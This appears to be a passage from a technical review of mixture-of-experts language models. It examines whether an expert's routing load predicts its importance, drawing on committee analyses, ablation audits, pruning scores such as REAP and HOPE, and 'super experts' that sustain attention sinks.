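| Model and layer | Committee size | Share of routing weight | Share under equal weights, m/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 2 | 3 | 43.9% | 37.5% |
| OLMoE, layer 8 | 2 | 29.7% | 25.0% |
| OLMoE, layer 16 | 3 | 44.0% | 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 3 | 4 | 66.3% | 66.7% |
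| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 11 | 3 | 60.7% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, layer 19 | 4 | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 3 | 4 | 54.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 33 | 5 | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, layer 46 | 3 | 50.9% | 37.5% |

The highest share, 70.5%, is less than four percentage points above what four of six equally weighted experts would hold. Some excess is also expected because the selection favours experts with high ranks. The method also partly explains why the committees are small. With k = 8, the nine areas have 72 top-k places in total, and each candidate must fill at least eight of them, so a layer can have at most nine candidates before the final selection.

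Both baselines assume that only the selected experts receive weight. The paper describes its routing weights as the router's probabilities for all experts, which could give a lower Gini coefficient for a single token. However, it reports that the fraction of experts in use starts at about 12% in OLMoE, 9% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite and 6% in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which is almost exactly k/N in each model. So in some layers, nearly all the weight went to the same k experts throughout the exam.

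### The last token of an exam question

The choice of token may explain why different subjects use nearly the same k experts. MMLU prompts usually end with "Answer:". Wang, Xu and colleagues do not print their template, but if they used this format, the last token was the same in every prompt, and its vector would carry information about the subject only through attention to earlier tokens. The committee could then consist of experts used when the model has to choose an answer letter, while other experts process the chemistry or law in the question.

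DeepSeek-V2-Lite had a Gini coefficient of 0.43 on math7K and 0.92 on MMLU, although the MMLU prompts covered nine subject areas, which should spread the load more widely than mathematics alone. This suggests that the choice of token matters a great deal. The comparison isn't exact, because He, Ding and colleagues counted activations over all of math7K, while Wang, Xu and colleagues averaged weights at one position per MMLU prompt. Recording all tokens of the MMLU prompts would be a more direct test.

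Concentration at the last token is also compatible with successful load balancing. The final tokens of exam prompts make up far less than k/N of any training corpus, so a perfectly balanced model could send them to the same k experts every time. The study therefore gives little reason to think that balancing losses oppose the model's natural routing, and it did not compare models trained with and without such losses.

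They varied k in OLMoE after training. Only 39% of the committee members found with k = 8 remained when they reduced k to 6, and 17% remained with k = 4. With k = 12 or 16, fewer than 30% remained. Changing k alters every layer's output and the criterion for candidates, so some turnover is unsurprising, but this much turnover fits poorly with a permanent core.

The researchers also found that in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" repeatedly activated the same committee experts in at least three areas, whereas technical terms were spread over many experts. They infer that the committee controls reasoning and grammar. A simpler explanation is that the router responds to a token's identity. The word "the" is the same in a physics question and a history question, so the router could send it to the same expert both times without that expert controlling anything.

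### Ordinary web text

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis for DeepSeek-V2-Lite on C4, a large collection of web pages. They used 100 texts in each of ten languages, with at most 512 tokens per text, and grouped the languages into four categories, which replaced the nine subject areas. In the 14 layers they report, committees of one to four experts received between 12.4% and 66.3% of the routing weight. They take this as evidence that the presence of such committees does not depend on the exam format.

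The committees' shares are again close to the baseline. The committees have 28 places across the 14 layers, an average of two per layer. With k = 6 and equal weights, they would hold an average of 33.3% of the weight per layer. The measured average was 32.7%. The paper gives no Gini coefficient for the web text.

It does give the ratio of a committee member's average weight to that of other experts, but many of these ratios don't match the weight shares in the same table. In seven layers, the printed ratio exceeds the one implied by the share by exactly 10, 20 or 30. In layer 22, for example, two experts hold 30.56% of the weight, which implies a ratio of 13.64, but the table gives 43.64. The shares are therefore safer to use than the ratios, although the mismatch casts some doubt on the whole table.

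The MMLU committees in these 14 layers have 32 members in total. Eight of these experts are also in the web-text committee of the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Some experts thus rank highly at the end of both kinds of text, but three quarters of the members change with the sample.

### Shared experts

DeepSeek-V2-Lite also has two shared experts, which the Standing Committee analysis leaves out. Ying, Lin and colleagues (2025) included shared experts in *Beyond Benchmarks*, a study of 13 released models. They estimated how much each neuron (a single unit inside an expert) directly contributes to the model's answer, and counted an expert as active on a question if any of its neurons ranked in the top 0.1% of the layer.

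In a comparison on MMLU, the ten most frequently active experts in the models with shared experts were all shared ones. Each shared expert in Qwen3-Next was active on more than 90% of the questions. GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model without shared experts, had much lower activation rates and spread the work over more experts.

Part of this difference follows from the design. A routed expert in DeepSeek-V2-Lite processes 9.4% of tokens on average, so a shared expert, which processes every token, has almost 11 times as many chances to pass the threshold. A routed expert's contribution is also multiplied by its gate weight, while a shared expert's is not. Even so, load statistics for such models are limited because they normally omit the shared experts, which contribute most consistently by this measure.

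### Masking the committee

Wang, Xu and colleagues tested whether committee experts matter for the answers by masking them in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time. They suppressed the committee's routing weights, rescaled the remaining weights and reran MMLU. The unmodified model answered 39% of questions correctly, 58% wrongly and 3% not at all. With the committee masked in layer 2, 10 or 26, accuracy fell to 12%, 9% and 3%, and the model left 36–38% of questions unanswered. Across all 11 layers they tested, accuracy with the committee masked ranged from 3% to 19%.

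These are large effects for changes to a single layer, but they do not grow with the amount of routing weight removed. Masking four experts with 66.3% of the weight in layer 3 left 17% of answers correct, while masking one expert with 22.1% in layer 21 left only 5%. Across the 11 layers, the rank correlation between the weight removed and the fraction of correct answers is 0.43, so removing more weight tended to go with better results. The layer's depth mattered far more, with a correlation of −0.98 between depth and the fraction of correct answers.

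With layer 26 masked, the model answered 62% of the questions but got only 5% of those right, whereas guessing among four options would give about 25%. A loss of knowledge alone would not push accuracy so far below chance, so the masking may have disrupted the form of the answers or biased the model towards particular letters.

Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their results with masking random experts, or experts outside the committee that were used about as often. Random experts would be a weak comparison because most experts in a layer receive little weight at the last token, so removing them might have little effect. Masking experts with similar use would show whether committee membership matters beyond heavy use. Expert 47 in layer 11 would be a suitable match. It missed the committee because it ranked in the top six in only seven areas, but its average routing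 weight was 0.86 on the paper's scale, close to the 0.90 to 0.93 of the three committee members.

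## Ablation tests of whether load predicts an expert's effect

Masking heavily used experts damages a model, but masking less-used experts might damage it just as much. Testing whether load predicts the damage therefore requires removing high-load and low-load experts under comparable conditions. One study compared experts that process the same token, and another compared groups of experts that receive the same amount of traffic.

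### Two experts at the same token

Engmann and colleagues examined four statistics that engineers use to choose experts for pruning. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, an older Alibaba model that sends each token to four of its 60 routed experts. On the test set of WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, they computed each expert's load, the norm and standard deviation of its activations, and its average gate weight on the tokens routed to it.

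Each test covered one statistic in one layer and used 200 token positions. At each position, the researchers ranked the active routed experts by the statistic. They set the output of the highest-ranked expert to zero and recorded how much the loss on the next token changed. Then they restored that expert and did the same with the lowest-ranked one. For example, if removing the busiest active expert raises the loss by 0.03 nat and removing the least busy one raises it by 0.01, the difference for that token is 0.02. These differences should be positive on average if load predicts importance.

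They report the effect size as Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. If the differences were normally distributed, the higher-ranked expert would matter more at 54% of tokens for a d of 0.1 and at 59% for a d of 0.23.

Engmann and colleagues ran 60 tests, one for each combination of four statistics, five layers and three models. To limit false positives among the 20 tests of each model, they required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 in a t-test. They also ran a Wilcoxon test, which uses the ranks of the differences and is less sensitive to a few extreme tokens, and treated a result as noise if the two tests disagreed. No result passed, and every effect size was below 0.23. The largest effect size for load was 0.163, in layer 20 of DeepSeek-V2-Lite.

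### How large an effect the audit could have missed

With 200 tokens per test, the 95% confidence intervals extend about 0.14 on either side of the estimate. An estimated effect has to reach about 0.22 to pass the corrected threshold, so a true effect of 0.1 would pass only about 5% of the time. The individual tests can therefore rule out large effects but not small ones. Engmann and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals are wide and claim only that no statistic has a reliably positive effect.

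They also argue that the signs vary between layers, as one would expect if there were no effect. Their results support this for load and average gate weight, but less so for the two activation statistics. The table summarises the 15 tests of each statistic, and its last row covers a control that ranked experts by their gate weight on the token itself.

| Statistic | Positive results, out of 15 | Lowest and highest d | Average d |
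|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 10 | −0.131 and 0.163 | 0.032 |
| Average gate weight when selected | 8 | −0.095 and 0.129 | 0.009 |
| Activation norm | 14 | −0.095 and 0.157 | 0.065 |
| Activation standard deviation | 12 | −0.098 and 0.222 | 0.060 |
| Gate weight on the token itself | 13 | −0.114 and 0.231 | 0.079 |

If the 15 tests were independent, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.036. The real margin may be larger, since tests on different layers of one model may use the same tokens. So load could have no effect per use or a very slight one, while activation norm probably has a small positive effect. But a measure with an effect size of 0.065 is of little practical use, because it would identify the more important of two experts only about 53% of the time.

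### The token's own gate weight

The control experiment used the same procedure as the audit. Only one of its 15 results passed the t-test threshold of 0.01, corrected for five tests per model. That result came from the last layer of OLMoE, where removing the expert with the highest gate weight did more damage than removing the one with the lowest (d = 0.231, p = 0.0013). The effect tended to grow with depth in OLMoE but did not grow comparably in the other two models.

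Engmann and colleagues take this result as evidence that their procedure had enough statistical power. It shows that 200 tokens can be enough to detect an effect of about 0.23, but the procedure could still miss smaller effects.

The researchers also held the control to a looser standard than the other tests. Its Wilcoxon p-value in OLMoE's last layer was 0.019, above the threshold of 0.01. In the main audit, they dismissed a very similar result for activation standard deviation in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE (d = 0.222, p = 0.002) because its Wilcoxon p-value was 0.036. The same rule would have rejected the control result. The audit therefore gives only weak evidence that a token's own gate weight is a better predictor than the corpus-wide statistics.

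A further analysis suggests why gate weight predicts so little. Across the experts of Qwen1.5-MoE, the rank correlation between gate weight and the change in the layer's output was between 0.56 and 0.74. Part of this correlation is expected, because the layer multiplies each expert's output by its gate weight. But the size of the change correlated only weakly with its effect on the model's final scores, at 0.08 in the first layer and 0.28 to 0.39 in the later layers tested. In OLMoE, this second correlation was strong only in the last layer. An expert with a larger gate weight therefore tends to change the layer's output more, but much of that change may not affect the model's prediction.

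### Removing seven of eight active experts

Engmann and colleagues also removed several active experts at once from one layer of OLMoE, taking those with the highest gate weights first. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, averaged over 500 token positions.

| Layer | 1 removed | 2 removed | 4 removed | 7 removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.051 | 0.068 |
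| 7 | 0.009 | 0.016 | 0.022 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.028 | 0.054 | 0.070 |
| 9 | 0.029 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.083 |
| 15 (last) | 0.082 | 0.155 | 0.290 | 0.431 |

In the tested layers from 0 to 9, removing seven of the eight active experts raised the loss by at most 0.083 nat. In the last layer, removing only the top expert raised it by about the same amount, and removing seven raised it by 0.431 nat, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.5.

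These averages hide large differences between tokens. With seven experts removed, the median rise in loss was below 0.02 nat in every tested layer. But for the worst-affected 5% of tokens in the last layer, the loss rose by at least 2.6 nats, which makes the correct next token about 14 times less likely.

Engmann and colleagues conclude that the earlier layers are so redundant that almost any method of choosing experts to remove would look harmless there. This would explain why pruning by an uninformative statistic can appear to work. But they removed experts from only one layer at a time. Damage could add up when experts are removed from many layers, or an expert in one layer could be compensating for a missing expert in another.

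### Effect per use and total effect

The audit compares experts that are active on the same token, so it tests whether busier experts matter more each time the router selects them. An expert's total effect is roughly its effect per use multiplied by how often it is selected. Load could therefore still be a useful guide to which single expert is safest to delete, despite the audit's null result.

The researchers also measured the loss only at the position where they removed the expert. This leaves out any harm to later tokens, which can be much larger. Su and colleagues found that three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B produce extremely large outputs on the first token of a text. Later layers then attend heavily to that token, a common pattern in language models called an attention sink. When Su and colleagues skipped these three experts, attention to the first token fell by about 90% and WikiText-2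 perplexity rose from 8.70 to 59.86, an increase of 1.93 nats in loss. When they skipped three random experts instead, perplexity was 8.71.

Load is a poor way to find such experts. The router gives them exceptionally high scores on the first token but spreads its scores more evenly on other tokens. The first token is 0.05% of a 2,048-token text, so the selection that matters most hardly affects an expert's load. Su and colleagues instead found these experts by their largest output values, which were 744, 540 and 430. The next highest in the model was 63.5.

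DeepSeek-V2-Lite has two such experts, in layers 3 and 4, and skipping them raised its perplexity from 6.31 to 10.75. Engmann and colleagues missed both because they tested only layers 1, 7, 13, 20 and 26 of this model. Testing layers 3 and 4 might not have revealed the effect either, because few randomly chosen positions are the first token of a text, and most of the harm would have appeared at other positions.

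### Zeroing an expert or replacing it

Engmann and colleagues set an expert's output to zero without letting the router choose a replacement. Cheng, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Matching the Training-Time Weight Rule in Inference-Time Expert Deactivation*, tested how much this choice matters. They disabled the same half of the experts in several ways, choosing those with the lowest activation scores in each layer, and measured perplexity on WikiText-2:

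| Model | Intact | Zeroed, no replacement | Replaced by the next-best experts | Zeroed, remaining gate weights rescaled to sum to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 10.89 | 798.58 | 232.77 | 16,072.70 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 9.00 | 17.21 | 45.20 | 258,621.64 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8.01 | 11.23 | 10.90 | 11.54 |

Replacement did less damage than zeroing in OLMoE but more in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, so results from one method may not carry over to the other.

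Rescaling severely damaged OLMoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite because these models do not rescale gate weights during training. In the first worked example, the two selected experts have unscaled weights of 0.385 and 0.233. Removing the second expert and rescaling the first expert's weight to 1 makes the first expert's contribution 2.6 times as large as it would be without rescaling. Qwen3-30B-A3B always rescales its weights, so rescaling did little extra harm there.

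Cheng and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which experts to disable, which bears on total effect. They disabled a quarter of OLMoE's experts and rescaled the remaining weights. Perplexity was 7,086 when they removed the least frequently selected experts and between 10,203 and 12,873 when they removed random ones. Losing the least-used experts therefore did less harm, which is consistent with the exposure argument. However, the rescaling ruined the model in every case, so the comparison is weak evidence about more careful removal.

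### Groups of experts with equal traffic

Wang, Ma and colleagues tested groups of experts in their looped models, each of which has 64 experts in its repeated block. They counted how often the router selected each expert across all passes on one sample of text. Starting with the least-used expert, they added experts in order of use until the group's share was as close as possible to 10% of all assignments. This gave groups of 9 to 12 experts.

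On a second sample, they masked the whole least-used group before the router selected experts, so that each token went to the best of the remaining experts with rescaled gate weights. They compared the rise in loss with that from masking each of 20 random groups, drawn from the busier experts and matched to the least-used group's share of traffic. The table gives the results for eight models after 20 and 100 billion training tokens. Losses are in nats, and "less harmful" is the number of the 20 random groups that raised the loss by less than the least-used group did.

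| Experts per layer, layers, passes | Attention | Least-used, 20B | Random mean, 20B | Less harmful, 20B | Least-used, 100B | Random mean, 100B | Less harmful, 100B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 8, 2 | Shared | 0.160 | 0.104 | 19 | 0.109 | 0.121 | 15 |
| 16, 4, 4 | Shared | 0.173 | 0.137 | 15 | 0.174 | 0.201 | 9 |
| 32, 2, 8 | Shared | 0.221 | 0.231 | 9 | 0.231 | 0.239 | 11 |
| 64, 1, 16 | Shared | 0.309 | 0.271 | 15 | 0.232 | 0.189 | 16 |
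| 8, 8, 2 | Separate | 0.141 | 0.087 | 19 | 0.134 | 0.113 | 12 |
| 16, 4, 4 | Separate | 0.185 | 0.109 | 20 | 0.131 | 0.196 | 13 |
| 32, 2, 8 | Separate | 0.162 | 0.151 | 12 | 0.136 | 0.236 | 11 |
| 64, 1, 16 | Separate | 0.298 | 0.287 | 15 | 0.235 | 0.269 | 16 |

In all 16 comparisons, ablating at least some of the random groups did less damage than ablating the least-used group. Wang, Ma and colleagues conclude that rarely used experts are not dispensable and that low load does not indicate low value.

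The least-used group never fell below the random range, but this is weak evidence by itself. If the group were no different from the random groups, it would have a 1 in 21 chance of being the least harmful in each comparison. Assuming that the comparisons are independent, it would have about a 46% chance of never being the least harmful in all 16.

The ranks are more informative. After 20 billion tokens, removing the least-used groups did more damage than removing 124 of the 160 random groups, clearly more than the 80 expected by chance. After 100 billion tokens, it was 103 of the 160, which could be due to chance.

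In six of the eight longer-trained models, ablating the least-used group did less damage than the mean for random groups, though in seven of the eight it did more damage than most of the random groups. The two comparisons differ because a few very harmful random groups raised the mean. In the model with 32 experts per layer and separate attention, ablating one random group raised the loss by 2.035 nats. Leaving that group out lowers the random mean from 0.236 to 0.141, close to the least-used group's 0.136. The very harmful groups may contain experts that the model depends on far more than would be expected from their load.

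Groups matched by traffic also contain different numbers of experts. In a typical case, the 11 least-used experts carry 10% of the traffic and the other 53 carry 90%. If those 53 share it about evenly, a random group of about six of them carries 10%. Masking the least-used group therefore removes nearly twice as many experts and leaves the router fewer replacements, which could account for some of the extra damage.

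Dividing the damage by the number of experts ablated gives a different result. With random group sizes estimated this way, ablating the least-used groups did less damage per expert than the random average in 14 of the 16 comparisons. This is only a rough guide, because the damage from ablating a group is not the sum of the damage from ablating each member, but it fits the exposure argument.

The test also covers only a moderate range of load. If 9 to 12 of 64 experts carry 10% of the traffic, they average 53% to 71% of their fair share. Experts with a few percent of their fair share could behave differently, for example because they had too little training to become useful.

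### Experts that matter on particular tokens

Other ablations suggest that total effects differ greatly between experts. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) estimated experts' contributions to arithmetic by removing them in different combinations. In a further test on harder problems, it reports that removing one high-contributing expert lowered accuracy about as much as removing the 70 lowest-contributing experts, which were about 27% of the total. Removing the single lowest-contributing expert slightly improved accuracy. These figures measure contribution, not load, so they do not show how much of the variation load could predict.

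An expert's effect can also be concentrated on a few prompts. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) tested models with hundreds of experts per layer by zeroing the most heavily weighted expert on a prompt. For a sentence about a patient with a serious diagnosis, removing one expert lowered the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9%. If this expert matters for only a few texts, its effect would be barely visible in an average over a large corpus.

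Herbst and colleagues found a similar dependence on text when they repeated their OLMoE test with prompts written for other experts in the same layer. The router consistently selected each expert on the prompts written for it, but in 80% of cases did not select it on the prompts written for other experts.

Choosing experts separately for each question can identify ones that matter for the answer. In *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026), disabling the experts attributed to a question turned 33–50% of correct answers into wrong ones, depending on the setting, compared with 3–8% for random sets of the same size. If the random sets were drawn from all the experts, most of those experts were probably not active on the question, so part of the gap may come from how often the disabled experts were used rather than how much each use affected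 the answer.

Exposure probably also contributes to the importance of shared experts. *Rethinking Routing Exploration in Modern Mixture-of-Experts* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) zeroed each expert in turn in a small model with two shared experts and 64 routed ones. Removing a shared expert raised perplexity far more than removing a routed one at all three training stages tested. As in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, exposure may not explain the whole gap, because gate weights scale down only the routed experts' outputs.

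Li, Ma and colleagues also replaced the learned router with random selection, one layer at a time. In the early and middle layers, this raised perplexity much less in the model with shared experts than in a comparable model without them. Load differences among routed experts may therefore be less informative about the output when shared experts contribute most of it.

### Perturbing the gates

A less drastic test than removing an expert is to change its router score slightly and see whether the prediction changes. Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What Gets Activated*, testing Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen1.5-MoE on emotion labelling, GSM8K and MMLU. They added a perturbation of size 1 to an expert's router scores, recomputed the gate weights, and measured the change in the model's output probabilities by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.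 They call the experts with the largest effects driver experts.

In the first worked example, raising expert 6's score from 1.5 to 2.5 swaps the two rescaled gate weights, so that expert 6 gets 0.622 and expert 3 gets 0.378. The layer output changes from (2.13, −0.87) to (2.87, −0.13). If both experts computed the same vector, the output would not change. The measure therefore depends on how much an expert differs from the others selected with it, which load does not reflect. But it could also give a low score to an essential expert that is insensitive to small changes in its weight.

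Hu and colleagues found that a few experts had strong effects and most had little. They also report that driver experts account for only a small fraction of activations, but this may be because there are few driver experts. If 5% of experts are drivers and receive 5% of assignments, their load is average. A rank correlation between each expert's effect and its activation frequency would show whether load predicts effect, but they do not report one.

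A partial comparison is possible because they also chose "domain experts" by a score that multiplies activation frequency on a task by the router's certainty. They then weakened the driver experts or the domain experts by multiplying their router scores by a factor such as 0.8. On emotion labelling, accuracy fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points over the three models when they weakened the driver experts, and by 6.7 when they weakened the domain experts. The falls were 6.6 and 2.0 points on GSM8K, and 0.8 and 1.2 points on MMLU, where the experts chosen partly by frequency mattered slightly more.

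These results suggest that measuring an expert's effect directly can find influential experts that frequency would miss, at least on some tasks. But the two groups overlap and may differ in size, and the experiments don't include weakening random experts for comparison. Multiplying a negative router score by 0.8 raises it, so the intervention may not always weaken an expert. Strengthening the domain experts and strengthening the driver experts also gave identical GSM8K accuracies in all three models, although weakening them did not, which may indicate a copying error in the results.

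*Disentangling Intrinsic Importance from Emergent Structure in Multi-Expert Orchestration* (2026) compares experts' ranking by how much routing they receive with their ranking by a gradient-based measure of importance, but in a system that coordinates ten separate expert models. The correlation between the two rankings was weak and inconsistent across tasks. With ten experts, a rank correlation has to exceed about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the comparison could have missed a moderate relationship.

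## Pruning studies of frequency as a guide to removal

A mixture-of-experts model needs memory for all its experts, even though each token uses only a few. Engineers therefore sometimes prune these models by deleting experts. *FN-Prune* (Li and Xu, 2027) deleted half the experts of Qwen3-30B-A3B, which reduced its size from 56.9 to 29.9 GiB.

In most pruning methods, engineers run the model on a sample of text, called the calibration data, and compute a score for every expert. They then delete the lowest-scoring experts in each layer, let the router choose among the rest, and test the smaller model, usually without retraining it. If they delete the same number of experts from each layer under two different scores, any difference in quality comes from which experts they deleted. Comparing frequency with other scores therefore tests how well load predicts an expert's total effect. Unlike most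 ablations, this test also includes the effects of deleting many experts at once and routing their tokens to the remaining ones.

### Four scores

Suppose the router selects expert i on $n_i$ calibration tokens. Four common scores are

$$n_i, \qquad A_i = \sum_{x:\,i\in S(x)} \lVert E_i(x)\rVert, \qquad M_i = \frac{A_i}{n_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{x:\,i\in S(x)} g_i(x)\,\lVert E_i(x)\rVert.$$

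Selection frequency, $n_i$, ranks a layer's experts in the same order as load share. The summed output norm, $A_i$, is the sum of the lengths of an expert's outputs, and the mean output norm, $M_i$, is their average length. Lasby and colleagues call the average gate-weighted output norm, $R_i$, REAP. Since $A_i = n_i M_i$, the summed output norm depends on frequency, whereas $M_i$ and $R_i$ do not.

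The choice of score can matter a great deal. Here are four made-up experts, each with the same output length and gate weight on every token that selects it:

| Expert | Selection frequency | Mean output norm | Gate weight | Summed output norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 1 | 0.25 | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| B | 2,000 | 4 | 0.05 | 8,000 | 0.20 |
| C | 1,000 | 5 | 0.20 | 5,000 | 1.00 |
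| D | 3,000 | 1.5 | 0.20 | 4,500 | 0.30 |

The first expert removed would be different under each score: C under frequency, D under summed output norm, A under mean output norm, and B under REAP. Expert C, the least used, has by far the highest REAP score.

### Deleting a quarter or half of the experts

Lasby and colleagues compared three of these scores on several models, deleting the same fraction of experts from every layer. The table gives the average score on coding benchmarks, in percent. Kimi K2 is an earlier model from the developer of Kimi K3, and Qwen3-Coder-480B is a large coding model from Alibaba.

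| Model | Experts deleted | Full model | Frequency | Summed output norm | REAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 25% | 55.8 | 55.3 | 55.4 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 50% | 55.8 | 45.2 | 53.0 | 54.1 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 25% | 58.0 | 55.0 | 57.1 | 58.5 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 50% | 58.0 | 30.8 | 48.7 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 25% | 63.6 | 51.6 | 62.3 | 62.4 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 50% | 63.6 | 1.0 | 58.0 | 61.9 |
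| Kimi K2 | 25% | 63.1 | 28.4 | 57.9 | 64.0 |
| Kimi K2 | 50% | 63.1 | 5.6 | 48.7 | 62.4 |

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, the choice of score made almost no difference when a quarter of the experts were deleted, but frequency did clearly worse than the other two scores when half were deleted. In Kimi K2, deleting even a quarter of the experts by frequency left a model that solved none of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The full model solved 55.4% and the REAP-pruned model 58.0%.

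Pruning by summed output norm worked much better than pruning by frequency, although both measures give higher scores to experts that the router selects often. With half its experts deleted, Qwen3-Coder-480B kept 58.0 points under the summed norm and 1.0 under frequency. Frequency therefore probably does poorly here mainly because it ignores the size of the outputs, not because it counts how often the router selects an expert.

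Frequency did better on some tasks. On mathematics, Qwen3-30B-A3B scored 86.5% when half its experts were removed using frequency, 86.4% using the summed output norm and 85.7% using REAP. The full model scored 88.7%. In GLM-4.5-Air, however, the corresponding scores were 61.3% for frequency, 80.9% for the summed output norm and 85.7% for REAP. The mathematics results, and all results for the larger models, come mostly from single runs, so small differences between scores mean little.

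### Adding interactions between experts

All four scores rate each expert separately and ignore interactions between experts. Tseng and colleagues therefore score whole sets of experts. For each pair in a layer, they compute

$$C_{ij} = \frac{1}{n_{ij}}\sum_{x:\,i,j\in S(x)} g_i(x)\lVert E_i(x)\rVert\; g_j(x)\lVert E_j(x)\rVert,$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of tokens that select both experts. $C_{ii}$ is close to the square of the REAP score. Their method, HOPE, looks for the set P of a given size with the lowest total $\sum_{i\in P}\sum_{j\in P} C_{ij}$.

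Suppose a layer must lose two of its three experts. $C_{ii}$ is 1.0 for experts A and B and 1.2 for expert C, so scoring each expert separately would lead to deleting A and B. If $C_{AB}$ is 0.8, $C_{AC}$ is 0.1 and $C_{BC}$ is 0.2, the total is 1.0 + 1.0 + 2 × 0.8 = 3.6 for A and B, 2.4 for A and C, and 2.6 for B and C. HOPE would delete A and C because their total is the lowest.

Tseng and colleagues deliberately leave frequency out of this formula. Their bound on pruning error implies dividing by the total number of tokens, which would give more weight to pairs that the router selects often. They divide by $n_{ij}$ instead so that rare pairs with large outputs do not get low values.

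The researchers compared HOPE with the four separate scores in 54 conditions, which combined three models, two sets of calibration data, several deletion rates and two groups of benchmarks. Frequency ranked last in 43 of them, REAP in five and HOPE in one. HOPE had the best average rank, 2.07 out of five.

The results for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts per layer, show when frequency fails as a guide to removal. The table gives average scores over eight benchmarks, on which the full model averaged 48.9. One calibration set contained coding exercises, and the other contained records of an AI agent working on software bugs.

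| Experts deleted | Frequency, coding data | REAP, coding data | HOPE, coding data | Frequency, agent data | REAP, agent data | HOPE, agent data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 48.4 | 48.5 | 48.5 | 46.6 | 48.4 | 49.0 |
| 20% | 47.5 | 48.2 | 48.8 | 33.0 | 48.1 | 48.1 |
| 25% | 43.9 | 48.7 | 48.5 | 30.4 | 47.1 | 47.3 |
| 30% | 34.1 | 48.5 | 48.1 | 28.0 | 48.1 | 46.4 |
| 40% | 36.1 | 43.2 | 46.9 | 22.5 | 45.7 | 45.6 |
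| 50% | 32.2 | 43.0 | 42.9 | 20.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |

With coding data, frequency was nearly as good as the other scores when up to 20% of experts were removed, and much worse from 30% onwards. With agent data, it already failed at 20%, where accuracy on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K was 26.0%, compared with 93.2% with coding data. REAP and HOPE kept accuracy above 92% at this level with either dataset. An expert that is rarely used in an agent's software work may be important for arithmetic, and frequency does not measure this.

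The interactions mattered much less than the switch away from frequency. HOPE beat REAP in only six of the 12 comparisons in this table. Its advantage was clearer on long software tasks with half the experts deleted, where it beat REAP every time, by 2.8 points on average.

### Three experts out of 6,144

Su and colleagues use the term "super experts" for the three experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that produce extremely large outputs on the first token. An expert qualifies if its largest output value is in the top 0.5% of all experts and exceeds a tenth of the highest value in the model, and if it is in a layer that helps create the extreme values described below. They skipped these experts whenever the router selected them and compared the damage with that from skipping the same number of random experts in the same layers. The table gives average accuracy over nine benchmarks and accuracy on GSM8K,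 in percent.

| Model | Super experts | Average, full model | Average, super experts skipped | Average, random experts skipped | GSM8K, full model | GSM8K, super experts skipped | GSM8K, random experts skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 3 | 70.2 | 55.0 | 70.2 | 89.6 | 42.4 | 89.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 2 | 60.3 | 43.9 | 60.2 | 37.8 | 9.8 | 37.2 |
| Mixtral | 1 | 67.8 | 49.4 | 67.7 | 57.3 | 24.3 | 57.8 |

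Random experts in any layer were equally harmless. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, skipping three of them gave an average of 70.4.

The damage was greater when the models had to write out long chains of reasoning. With its reasoning mode on, Qwen3-30B-A3B's average score on a set of harder benchmarks fell from 69.4 to 4.0. On one mathematics competition, it went from solving 80% of the problems to solving none. On mathematics problems, it typically repeated the same text until it reached the length limit.

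The score of DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, fell from 75.6 to 1.8 when its ten super experts were removed, although its perplexity rose only from 3.33 to 5.18. An engineer who checked only perplexity could badly underestimate the damage. The comparison with removing random experts is less fair for this model, because five of its super experts are shared experts and a random choice would almost always pick routed ones.

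### How super experts support attention

In Qwen3-30B-A3B, expert 68 in layer 1 produces the first extreme values, and the residual connection adds them to the first token's vector. Expert 92 in layer 2 and expert 82 in layer 3 then add to them, and the resulting values persist through nearly all later layers.

The extreme values change how attention treats the first token. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every token's vector to a standard size. A few huge entries dominate the first token's vector, so rescaling makes its other entries very small. Attention then computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. Matches between queries and keys determine which tokens receive attention, and the value is the information a token passes on. All three vectors are short for the first token, but its key aligns closely enough with other tokens' queries to attract most of their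 attention.

Attention to the first token is useful because the weights in each attention head (one of several parallel attention calculations in a layer) must sum to 1, even when no token is relevant. The first token's value vector is short, so attending to it adds almost nothing to the other tokens. Without the super experts, this attention goes to ordinary tokens and mixes unwanted information into the text's representation in layer after layer.

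Su and colleagues traced the effect to one weight in each of the three experts. These weights produce the extreme values, and removing all three was enough to make Qwen3-30B-A3B produce repetitive text.

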